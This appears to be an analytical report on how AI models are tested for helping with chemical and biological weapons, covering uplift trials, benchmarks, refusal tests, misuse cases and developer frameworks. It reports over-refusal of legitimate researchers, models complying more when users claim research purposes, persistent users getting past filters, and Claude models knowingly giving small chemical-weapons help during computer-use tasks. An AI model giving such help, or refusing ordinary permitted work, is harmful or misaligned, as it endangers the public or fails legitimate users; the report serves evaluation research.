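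Gupta and colleagues explain how they handled disagreements between graders, but not how often graders agreed. They do not name the model, which they call a pre-release frontier model. Most seriously, they do not make clear which safeguards were active. If the model could refuse, a lack of uplift might reflect refusals rather than an inability to help with chemical and biological plans. Amazon's framework itself separates tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards.

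Another Amazon report gives evidence for this worry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants that also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. According to the report, the results for the other three domains confirmed that Amazon's existing safety systems worked. That conclusion makes sense only if those systems were active during the study.

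The two papers may well describe the same study, with the smaller participant count reflecting exclusions, but neither says so. Counting the Nova report as an independent replication would be a mistake. If both papers describe the same study, its chemical and biological results are weaker evidence about capability than they first appear.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of radiological help that the trial had identified, and updated the system that filters its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it with the same criteria. They give no figures for the retest, such as the number of participants or the size of any remaining uplift. The claim is hard to assess without these figures, because a small retest could easily miss an effect that was only slightly above the threshold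 to begin with.

Gupta and colleagues recommended finding out why the model had improved the operational side of chemical plans, but gave this low to medium priority, compared with high priority for the radiological finding. They consider scientific help more important than operational help for chemical and biological attacks. That is reasonable if scientific difficulties stop most plots, but chemical plots also fail because police find them, so operational help is worth re-examining.

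## What do the other capability tests show, and why is chemistry tested less?

Other researchers' tests range from exams that a computer can mark in minutes to weeks of supervised laboratory work. The closer a test comes to what an attacker would have to do, the longer it takes and the more it costs, so far more results come from the easy tests.

| Type of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
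|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model knows relevant facts | Whether a person could draw those facts out and use them |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can get dangerous material from the model | Whether someone without their training could do the same |
| Written plans | Whether the model improves a novice's plan | Whether the plan would work |
| Computer-based tasks | Whether novices solve scientific problems better with the model | Practical skill |
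| Supervised laboratory work | Whether novices complete real procedures more often | Getting materials and premises, avoiding the police and using a weapon |

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how dangerous its answers are. They know what to ask and notice mistakes, so they can find the most help a model can give. But Gupta and colleagues point out that a harmful answer alone does not measure uplift, so the last three kinds of test compare how people perform with and without the model.

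Even the laboratory tests differ from a real attack, which would be easier in some ways and harder in others. A real attacker may have months to spend and a strong motive, but also has to work in secret, without a well-stocked laboratory and a safety course.

### Written plans for a biological attack

The first trials asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. In 2024 the research organisation RAND reported on 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with only the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people the same year and found at most a mild uplift. Both trials used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

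Anthropic got a more worrying result in 2025. In its planning trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without a model. This was one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards than its predecessors. But each condition had only eight to ten people, so one unusually good participant could change the average a lot.

Reflection, the developer of Beam, had this problem in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a virus that caused a past pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The Kimi group had a mean score of 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi mean falls to about 1.1.

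Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this because it had no group without a model. The trial does suggest that most people with no scientific background make no useful progress in five hours, even with help from a strong model.

The user who scored 56 deserves more attention than the averages, because one capable attacker is enough to do harm. With one such result among ten users, the share of similar people who would do as well could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. A developer would want to know whether that person was unusually good at using the model, had some relevant knowledge or was just lucky. An average doesn't show this kind of result, and trials with eight or ten people per group will often miss it.

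### Novices at a computer

Scientific problems with known answers are easier to grade than attack plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. "In silico" means done on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered written questions over two months, alternating between using several models and only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems, each with one of these two setups.

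Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for a ratio of odds, which compares right answers with wrong ones. The effect is still very large, although the novices with models got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

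Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, experts 22.2 per cent, and novices with only the internet 5.1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had no model and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

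The models gave people an advantage on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem, where everyone received the scientific paper that described the underlying method. People without models scored 58 per cent and people with them 53 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models didn't help because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information. If so, much of the models' value to novices lies in finding the right information, and they help less when somebody has already found it. The result is not very reliable, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

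### Novices in the laboratory

Very few researchers have watched novices do the physical work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, working with OpenAI, ran a ten-person pilot in which novices tried to get bacteria to produce insulin and then purify it. The laboratory reported that AI can improve novices' skills in complex experiments. Researchers can learn from a pilot this small how to run a larger trial, but they can't reliably estimate from it how much the AI helped.

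The larger trial is the Active Site one mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

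The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks in an equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them methods or told them which materials to choose. Three of the tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

Four people with models managed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of about 40 and 19 per cent when they planned the trial, but the work proved much harder for both groups.

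With only nine successes in total, the main result is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase in a 6.6 per cent success rate.

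The models looked more helpful on the individual tasks. People who had them did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in keeping a cell culture alive and healthy, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference for this task was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance could have depended on how well the work was going.

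Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of which were reached by more people with models than without. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps came one after another and the same people who reached an early step went on to the later ones.

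These results probably reflect a modest benefit. It is plausible that there is no benefit, but a fivefold increase on a typical task is implausible. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. No laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 appears to have been published. Reflection has started laboratory trials for its more capable models but has not reported results.

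### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The computer study found a large effect, while the laboratory trial found at most a modest one. The two studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference.

Users don't get all the help that models could give them. SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, found that o3 scored 44 per cent on its own, well above the 28 per cent scored by novices who could consult o3 and other models. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on several other tests. Novices often don't know what to ask or which of two conflicting answers to trust. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the people with models never gave the models a picture of their work. Using the models more doesn't seem to solve this, however, since the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing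 cells.

Physical skill is another part of the explanation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what careful technique looks like. Over the weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Laboratory work also differs from an exam in that one wrong choice of material can ruin weeks of work, whereas exam answers are marked separately. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct materials about equally often.

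Virologists scored only 22 per cent on the virology test, yet they run laboratories successfully. They can work out what probably went wrong in a failed experiment and try again. The test measures little of that ability, so a model that doubles their score is not necessarily twice as useful as a virologist.

Knowledge tests are most informative when a model does badly. A model that fails easy questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be a good guide for a novice, and McCaslin and colleagues accept such a failure as a way to rule out a dangerous capability. Few leading models still fail, so these tests can now rarely show that one is safe. Reflection compared 13 open models on SecureBio's test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and all scored at least 48 per cent, against a reference score of 31 per cent for experts.

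### The chemical evidence

The only published controlled trial of human uplift that covers chemistry appears to be the four-domain one by Gupta and colleagues, which tested written plans. Nobody seems to have published a chemical equivalent of the computer study or the laboratory trial, though companies may have run private tests.

The remaining tests are mostly multiple-choice questions. The best-known set is WMDP-Chem, the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 questions with four possible answers each. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a chemical weapon, and left out anything too sensitive to publish.

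The Beam report relies on WMDP-Chem for its chemical benchmark. The table compares Beam's score with its results on the four biological knowledge tests.

| Test | Questions | Beam | Human comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 96 | 37.9% | 14% |
| Virology, text only | 107 | 52% | 21.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 100 | 61% | 31% |
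| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 62.4% | None given |

The two fields have similar numbers of questions, with 503 for biology and 408 for chemistry, but Reflection reported no chemical counterpart to the multi-step tasks or the twenty-person trial.

Beam's highest score in the table is in chemistry, but scores are not comparable across the tests. Three of the biological tests require the model to select every correct statement from a list, with no credit for a partly correct selection, and the advanced problems require a written answer. Each WMDP-Chem question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. If Beam guessed at random on every question it could not answer, its score of 62.4 per cent would mean that it could answer about half. The same calculation gives about 71 per cent for GLM-5.3, the best of the compared models, which scored 78.2 per cent.

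The testing method probably makes Beam look weaker at chemistry than it is. On the biological tests, Reflection let the model reason at length before answering. For chemistry, it followed the benchmark's standard method, which checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, without any reasoning first. Someone using Beam for chemistry would normally get answers that the model had reasoned through.

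Reflection concluded from WMDP-Chem and outside evaluations that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of general public science. WMDP-Chem is poor evidence for that because it omits the more sensitive material by design, so a model could know a great deal of that material and get the same score. The test is better suited to Reflection's other claim, that Beam knows no more than comparable open models, several of which scored higher.

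The most famous chemical result comes from a different kind of AI, drug-discovery software. In 2020 the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, to speak about how others might misuse such software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the invitation led to the experiment described earlier, in which the firm used its software to look for poisons. The firm published the result in 2022.

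In a report for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, Chaudhry and Klein stress that this took only some programming, public data and an old computer. They argue that such software could widen access to chemical weapons. The software made it easy to list candidate poisons, but it did not make any of them. According to an article on AI and biological weapons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, scientists still have to check a computer's results by experiment. The same is true of predicted poisons.

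The experiment also had no novices and no comparison group. Specialists in drug discovery ran their own software, so at most it counts as expert red-teaming. It gives a good reason to worry about well-trained chemists who want something new, but a much weaker reason to worry about an amateur with a chatbot. Tests of language models would not detect this risk, because the software that designed the molecules was not a chatbot.

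### What developers' reports leave out

Developers usually publish their results in a model report, which accompanies a new model and describes its safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed their reporting standard, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets full, partial or no credit for each. The score measures how clearly a developer describes its tests, so a report could score well even if the tests were bad or the model was dangerous.

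*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

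Such omissions can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both got 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version with a single correct choice per question. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, o3 got 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

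The reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already getting more detailed. The Beam report does better on some of these points. It gives human comparison scores for its biological knowledge tests, along with each test's limitations and number of questions.

STREAM, like many developers, treats chemical and biological tests as a single category, "ChemBio", which makes it easy to overlook how little of the testing is chemical. Reed and colleagues list 12 benchmarks or variants of benchmarks from the three reports. Only one, WMDP, has chemistry in its description, and it also covers biology. It appeared in Google DeepMind's report. The descriptions of the benchmarks listed for o3 and Claude Opus 4 don't mention chemistry.

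### Possible reasons for the gap

Developers rarely explain why they test chemistry less, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they do. One company's safety framework covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company a score of zero for justifying what it left out.

Legal limits are a weak explanation for why chemistry is tested less, because nobody could run a trial in which novices make either a nerve agent or a pandemic virus. Hong and colleagues got round this in biology by having people practise the general techniques on a stand-in. Chemists could presumably do something similar, although it might be harder to find a stand-in that is realistic but teaches nothing dangerous. Legal limits matter even less for tests of written plans, since Gupta and colleagues tested both fields in the same way.

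Cost better explains the lack of laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues paid 153 people by the hour for eight weeks and had to equip and staff a laboratory. Reflection's planning trial took twenty people five hours each, a hundred hours in total, plus the work of the experts who wrote the marking scheme and graded the plans. A company that can afford a planning trial for biology can also afford one for chemistry.

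Large trials get funding in other fields too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 people, commissioned by the British government's AI Security Institute. As part of the background, RAND cited the first real cases of people misusing models for cyberattacks. If real attacks were the main reason to study a field, chemistry would come before biology.

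Severity explains the pattern better, because the choice of subjects suggests testers had the worst case in mind. Reflection picked a pandemic virus, and Hong and colleagues modelled the making of a virus, though most biological plots have involved toxins or bacteria. When time is short, it makes sense to put the most catastrophic threat first and put more effort into biology, but that doesn't justify stopping at a multiple-choice test for chemistry.

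Biology is probably also tested more because more ready-made tests exist for it. SecureBio provided the tests or the human comparison scores for all seven of Beam's automated biological evaluations, and a biosecurity funder helped to pay for the Active Site trial. A developer that wants to test biology can therefore get most of what it needs from existing sources. Chemistry seems to have no organisation comparable to SecureBio, so a developer would have to find experts and write its own tests. Concern about severity may have created this difference, because donors who worry about pandemics paid for biosecurity groups.

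Finally, developers may assume that chemical attackers don't need AI. This is plausible for attacks with common industrial chemicals, which require little scientific help, but less convincing for nerve agents. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI makes their production and use "marginally but consequentially more probable". He also notes that lone attackers have relied on crude toxins such as ricin because the plants that contain them escape export controls. If control of materials is what has kept amateurs away from nerve agents, better explanations of the chemistry would not remove the main barrier, which weakens his case for worrying about AI.

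His article is an opinion piece, and so far no trial settles the matter. The trial by Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for chemistry, but that may be because written plans are a poor measure of it. A chemist with some training who needs help when a reaction fails might gain much more than a novice writing a plan, and nobody has published a trial with such chemists.

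## How is a model's willingness to help measured?

Testers measure a model's willingness to help by sending it requests that it ought to refuse and grading its answers. Capability trials, some of which run with safeguards switched off, don't measure this.

### How testers build and grade a refusal test

Testers can list the tasks an attacker would face, including practical ones such as avoiding the police, and write requests for each. They also write versions of a request that differ only in the purpose the user gives. One might mention a wish to hurt people, another might mention research, and another might give no reason. If the model complies more often with one version, its compliance depends on what users say about their purpose.

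Graders then place each answer on a scale from full refusal to full compliance. Partial answers fall in between, as do answers that open with a warning and then supply everything the user asked for. Refusals are fairly easy to identify, but correctness is harder to judge because the grader must know the subject. It is also harder to tell whether an answer adds anything to public sources, because graders must compare it with what a competent person could find by searching.

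Without those last two judgements, a refusal rate can rank models in the wrong order. In an invented example, testers send 100 harmful requests to each of two models.

| Responses out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals | 60 | 80 |
| Warnings followed by the full content | 10 | 15 |
| Other answers | 30 | 5 |
| Answers that are correct and add to public sources | 4 | 16 |

Model B refuses more often than Model A but gives four times as much useful help. A grader who counted Model B's warnings as refusals would report a refusal rate of 95 per cent, even though the answers with warnings still gave the user the content. Most of Model A's answers are wrong or repeat what is already on the web. Its developer should still worry, because a more knowledgeable successor that refused no more often would be much more dangerous.

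Counting useful answers isn't enough either, since sixteen answers about an irritant gas could matter less than one about a contagious pathogen. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) likewise warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating, because safety depends on how serious the help is.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism is a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet. In July 2026 it published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it calls the first AI test built specifically to assess terrorist misuse. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each replied to a single typed question in English, and the testers didn't try again after a refusal.

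| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Opening refusal, then the content anyway | 15% |
| All other responses | 28% |
| Usable help beyond what a web search easily finds | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user said it was for research | 42% |

The first three rows add up to 100 per cent, and the others are separate measures of the same responses. Counting the second row as refusals would give a refusal rate of 72 per cent. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the share of usable answers at 32 per cent. If none of those was a full refusal, about three-quarters (32 ÷ 43) of the responses that weren't full refusals gave real help, and the rest were presumably wrong, vague or easy to find elsewhere.

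The stated purpose made a difference of 25 percentage points, which is too large to be chance. If the testers divided the questions evenly among three versions (harmful, neutral and research), each version had about 830 responses, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points. Inquirer makes the gap look smaller by comparing the 42 per cent with a different measure, the 32 per cent of answers that were usable.

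Tech Against Terrorism treats this gap as a weakness because the technical content of the request was the same each time. That view is right for material that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, since a chatbot usually can't check who is asking. It is less clearly right for milder material. A librarian would also more readily give a book on poisons to a student than to someone who had just threatened a neighbour. Compliance rates alone don't show which kind of material the models gave to the supposed researchers, so a breakdown of the usable answers by purpose would be more informative.

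The overall figures also don't measure the chance that a typical chatbot user will get help, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and the average gives a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the pilot deliberately included two models altered this way, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Without those two, the rate of full refusals rises from 57 to about 61 per cent, assuming every model answered the same number of questions.

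The differences between unaltered models matter more. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest in the unaltered group. Whether a model was open or closed did not determine its ranking, at least before it was altered.

### What the pilot shows about chemical and biological requests

The pilot provides little evidence for comparing chemical and biological weapons. It covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list (151 in the press release), and its main weapons category combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with explosives. In that category, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. The examples for those nine are about explosives, so the count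 doesn't show whether any model gave serious help with a pathogen or a nerve agent.

The number of models that give dangerous help at least once also depends on how many questions they are asked, so tests of different lengths could produce very different counts for the same models. A model that gives dangerous help 1 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten questions, but a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

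Tech Against Terrorism reports that the models refused only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons, compared with about 80 per cent of those about explosives. The press release has no figure for biological weapons, so it doesn't show whether models are more willing to help with chemical or biological weapons.

The chemical figure is also rough. If the testers spread the questions evenly over the 26 types, there were about 96 responses on improvised chemical weapons, and the true refusal rate for such questions could be from about 24 to 43 per cent. Each model would have given only three or four of these responses, too few to rank the models on this subject.

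Even so, a gap of more than 40 points between explosives and improvised chemical weapons is hard to dismiss. A likely explanation is that developers trained their models to recognise the best-known threats. A request about a bomb is obviously about a weapon, whereas one about a common chemical may look like a question about cleaning or workplace safety. If so, safeguards are weakest for the kind of chemical weapon that non-state attackers have used most. This matters less if the answers only repeated information that is easy to find, but the refusal figure does not show how many did.

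The result for improvised weapons may not apply to nerve agents. Names such as sarin are at least as recognisable as those of explosives, so models may well refuse requests about nerve agents far more often.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative floor, partly because each test was a single question. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) mentions separate research in which persistent users got past the safety filters of major chatbots in about five turns. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will refuse five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, but a single question is clearly an easy test for a model to pass. The results are a floor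 only in the sense that they leave out persistence, because a sample with fewer obscure or altered models might have given a lower average.

Tests that ask single questions also miss how models behave when they carry out tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic reported new tests in which its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models could operate a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that both models were more open to misuse in some of these settings, and in some instances knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons. Claude ranked among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation may still be less careful during a longer task.

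Anthropic's finding is unusual among developers' results in being about chemistry. The report on Beam, for instance, covers refusals only in biology.

### Refusing legitimate chemists and biologists

Every request in the pilot was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score, even though it would have been useless to a hospital toxicologist. Refusing legitimate requests is called over-refusal. Testers can measure it with a second set of requests that use similar vocabulary but have an ordinary purpose, such as treating a poisoning or developing a vaccine. The rates of over-refusal and of answering harmful requests are meaningful only together, because a developer can nearly always improve one by making the other worse.

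Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because legitimate questions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about poisons or pathogens for good reasons, and 100 ask because they want to hurt someone. A safeguard that blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones would block 95 would-be attackers and 10,000 legitimate users, or about 105 legitimate users for every attacker. Cutting over-refusal to 0.1 per cent would still block more than ten legitimate users for every attacker.

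These figures are invented, but developers face the same trade-off. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives told staff its models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company, by contrast, restricted its Claude Fable 5 model on a wide range of biology research questions that could serve good or harmful ends.

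A cautious model probably turns away more legitimate users in chemistry than in biology. Detailed questions about altering a dangerous virus come mostly from a fairly small group of professionals, whom a company could try to verify. Questions about toxic industrial chemicals come from cleaners, farmers, factory workers, students and worried parents. If a model refused these questions as readily as it refuses questions about explosives, it would inconvenience many more people, including some trying to avoid an accident.

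### What ChatGPT users asked

Testers choose their own questions, so their results don't show how often real people ask for this kind of help. The Wall Street Journal provided some evidence in July 2026, when it reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and no American law required it to.

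Much of the coverage led with biological weapons, but OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. That loosely matches the incident record, in which crude poisons are far more common than pathogens. The match is only loose because "poisons" could include toxins such as ricin, and because someone who wants to poison one relative is not planning a mass-casualty attack. Herald Business reports that the biological questions included some on spreading pathogens and on a measles virus that could resist the vaccine.

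People may ask such questions out of curiosity, to test the safeguards or because they mean to hurt someone, and a question on its own rarely shows which. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* describes one user who asked about ricin, received a detailed explanation and then referred to killing their parents. The remark is evidence of intent, unless it was a joke. Users asked Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok similar questions, but CybersecAsia says it is unclear whether they were malicious or testing the systems.

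A few hundred people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but the number includes only those OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag suspicious content and behaviour, so the count depends on what they can detect. They are more likely to catch someone who openly asks for a weapon than a trained chemist who asks a series of ordinary-looking questions. An increase in the count could also reflect better detection rather than more people asking.

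The accounts disagree about when the conversations took place. Pearl puts them in the summer of 2025, The Decoder says they have taken place since that summer, and Realitatea dates the ones that experts analysed to early 2026. OpenAI says its safeguards have become much stronger, so conversations from 2025 would be weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

They do show that safeguards on a widely used model failed with real people, not just in a laboratory test. It is less clear how much the answers would have helped, because the experts' reported verdict covers accuracy, not what the answers offered beyond a web search.

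The New York Times described another set of alarming transcripts earlier in 2026, but those came from biosecurity experts whom AI companies consult to test their products, not from these users. One of the experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions that he "hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist. His account is worrying evidence of what a model will tell a specialist unprompted, but it doesn't show that terrorists are asking chatbots for such information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

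### Scientists who used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says no private company had published such cases before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Safeguards blocked the funding application, but Claude later helped to edit related research |
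| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weaker models helped to plan experiments and analyse data over several weeks |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Claude drafted a whole funding application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venoms, with painkillers as the stated goal | Safeguards mostly did not intervene |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Safeguards mostly did not intervene |

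The New York Times headline on these cases, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), is stronger than Anthropic's own description, in which the users' intentions are unknown and Claude helped with much of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but some of the users returned within days.

In the bird flu case, Anthropic's safeguards on its better models left the researcher with weaker ones, which the company judges gave mostly clerical help. This is a good result for the safeguards, but it depended on which model gave the answers, and a refusal rate would not have captured that. The researcher received thousands of answers, which most tests of willingness would have counted as compliance.

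The venom and toxin cases show a limit of the same safeguards. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop professionals working on new toxins. A test made up of a novice's questions would not reveal this limit. Anthropic adds that openly stating a harmful purpose often suggests an unsophisticated user, since more capable users can present their work as ordinary research. The 42 per cent compliance rate in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot is therefore a better guide to how models treat careful attackers than the 17 per cent rate, which is mainly relevant to careless ones.

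None of the five cases involves a terrorist group, and several have links to state institutions or national research programmes. They are therefore weak evidence about non-state actors, though they show what help a trained insider might get. Anthropic also picked its most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The company's wider review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states gives a better idea. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

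Outsiders can't check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It had a good reason, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

The report covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to conventional weapons, but not chemical weapons. People may still have asked Claude about them. Anthropic may not have looked as hard for those requests, or may have found nothing it considered new. The most detailed account of misuse that an AI company has published describes five biological cases and no chemical ones, while the questions OpenAI flagged were mostly about poisons. The two companies' choices about what to look for and publish could explain much of that difference.

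### Plots in which attackers used AI

The clearest evidence of intent comes from people who planned or carried out violence. Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly reported cases in which terrorists, extremists or mass attackers used AI for practical help. Its tracker contains more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them.

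The press release doesn't break the cases down by weapon. The examples of AI use in Inquirer involve arson, a school stabbing, explosives and drones, but no chemical or biological attacks. Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Cambridge researchers that they had used several chatbots to plan attacks, design explosive devices and maintain their weapons. Pearl describes a report that the group also asked for advice on modifying motorcycles to jump, and says a decent book would probably have helped just as much.

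The lack of chemical and biological cases in the tracker is only slightly reassuring. Binder's data show no more than ten chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events in any year since 2017, so a list of 30 violent cases would probably contain few of them even if everyone who planned such an attack used a chatbot. Cases also become public late, many only when prosecutors bring charges. The tracker can show that violent people use chatbots, but not that they avoid them for chemical or biological work.

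Experts disagree about what this use adds. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at a Singapore research institute, told the German broadcaster DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts AI will make them more successful. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he compares a chatbot to a coach rather than a manual, and thinks models let people with little time or ability get much further and much faster.

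Hadley's comparison is most persuasive for tasks where the attacker can try something, describe what went wrong and ask again. Many chemical and biological tasks work this way, so a test of single questions could understate the danger. But a coach who can't see the work and sometimes gives bad advice is less useful, as the novices in the Active Site laboratory found. To examine this, testers could grade whole conversations for accuracy and added help, and report results for chemical and biological requests separately.

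## How do AI developers and governments treat the two in their rules?

Most leading AI developers have published a framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. These frameworks usually put chemical and biological weapons under the same threshold. Some of the thresholds still treat the two differently in effect, because they also require a level of harm that a biological attack could plausibly cause but a chemical attack almost certainly could not.

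### One threshold for two weapons

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the Amazon framework that Gupta and colleagues applied in their trial. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1 in its reports on new models) and novel weapons (CB-2).

| Developer | Weapons under the threshold | Whose ability it concerns | Evidence that triggers it |
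|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant background | A judgement that the model could help, even without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemical and biological, known | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A judgement, with no test fixed in advance |
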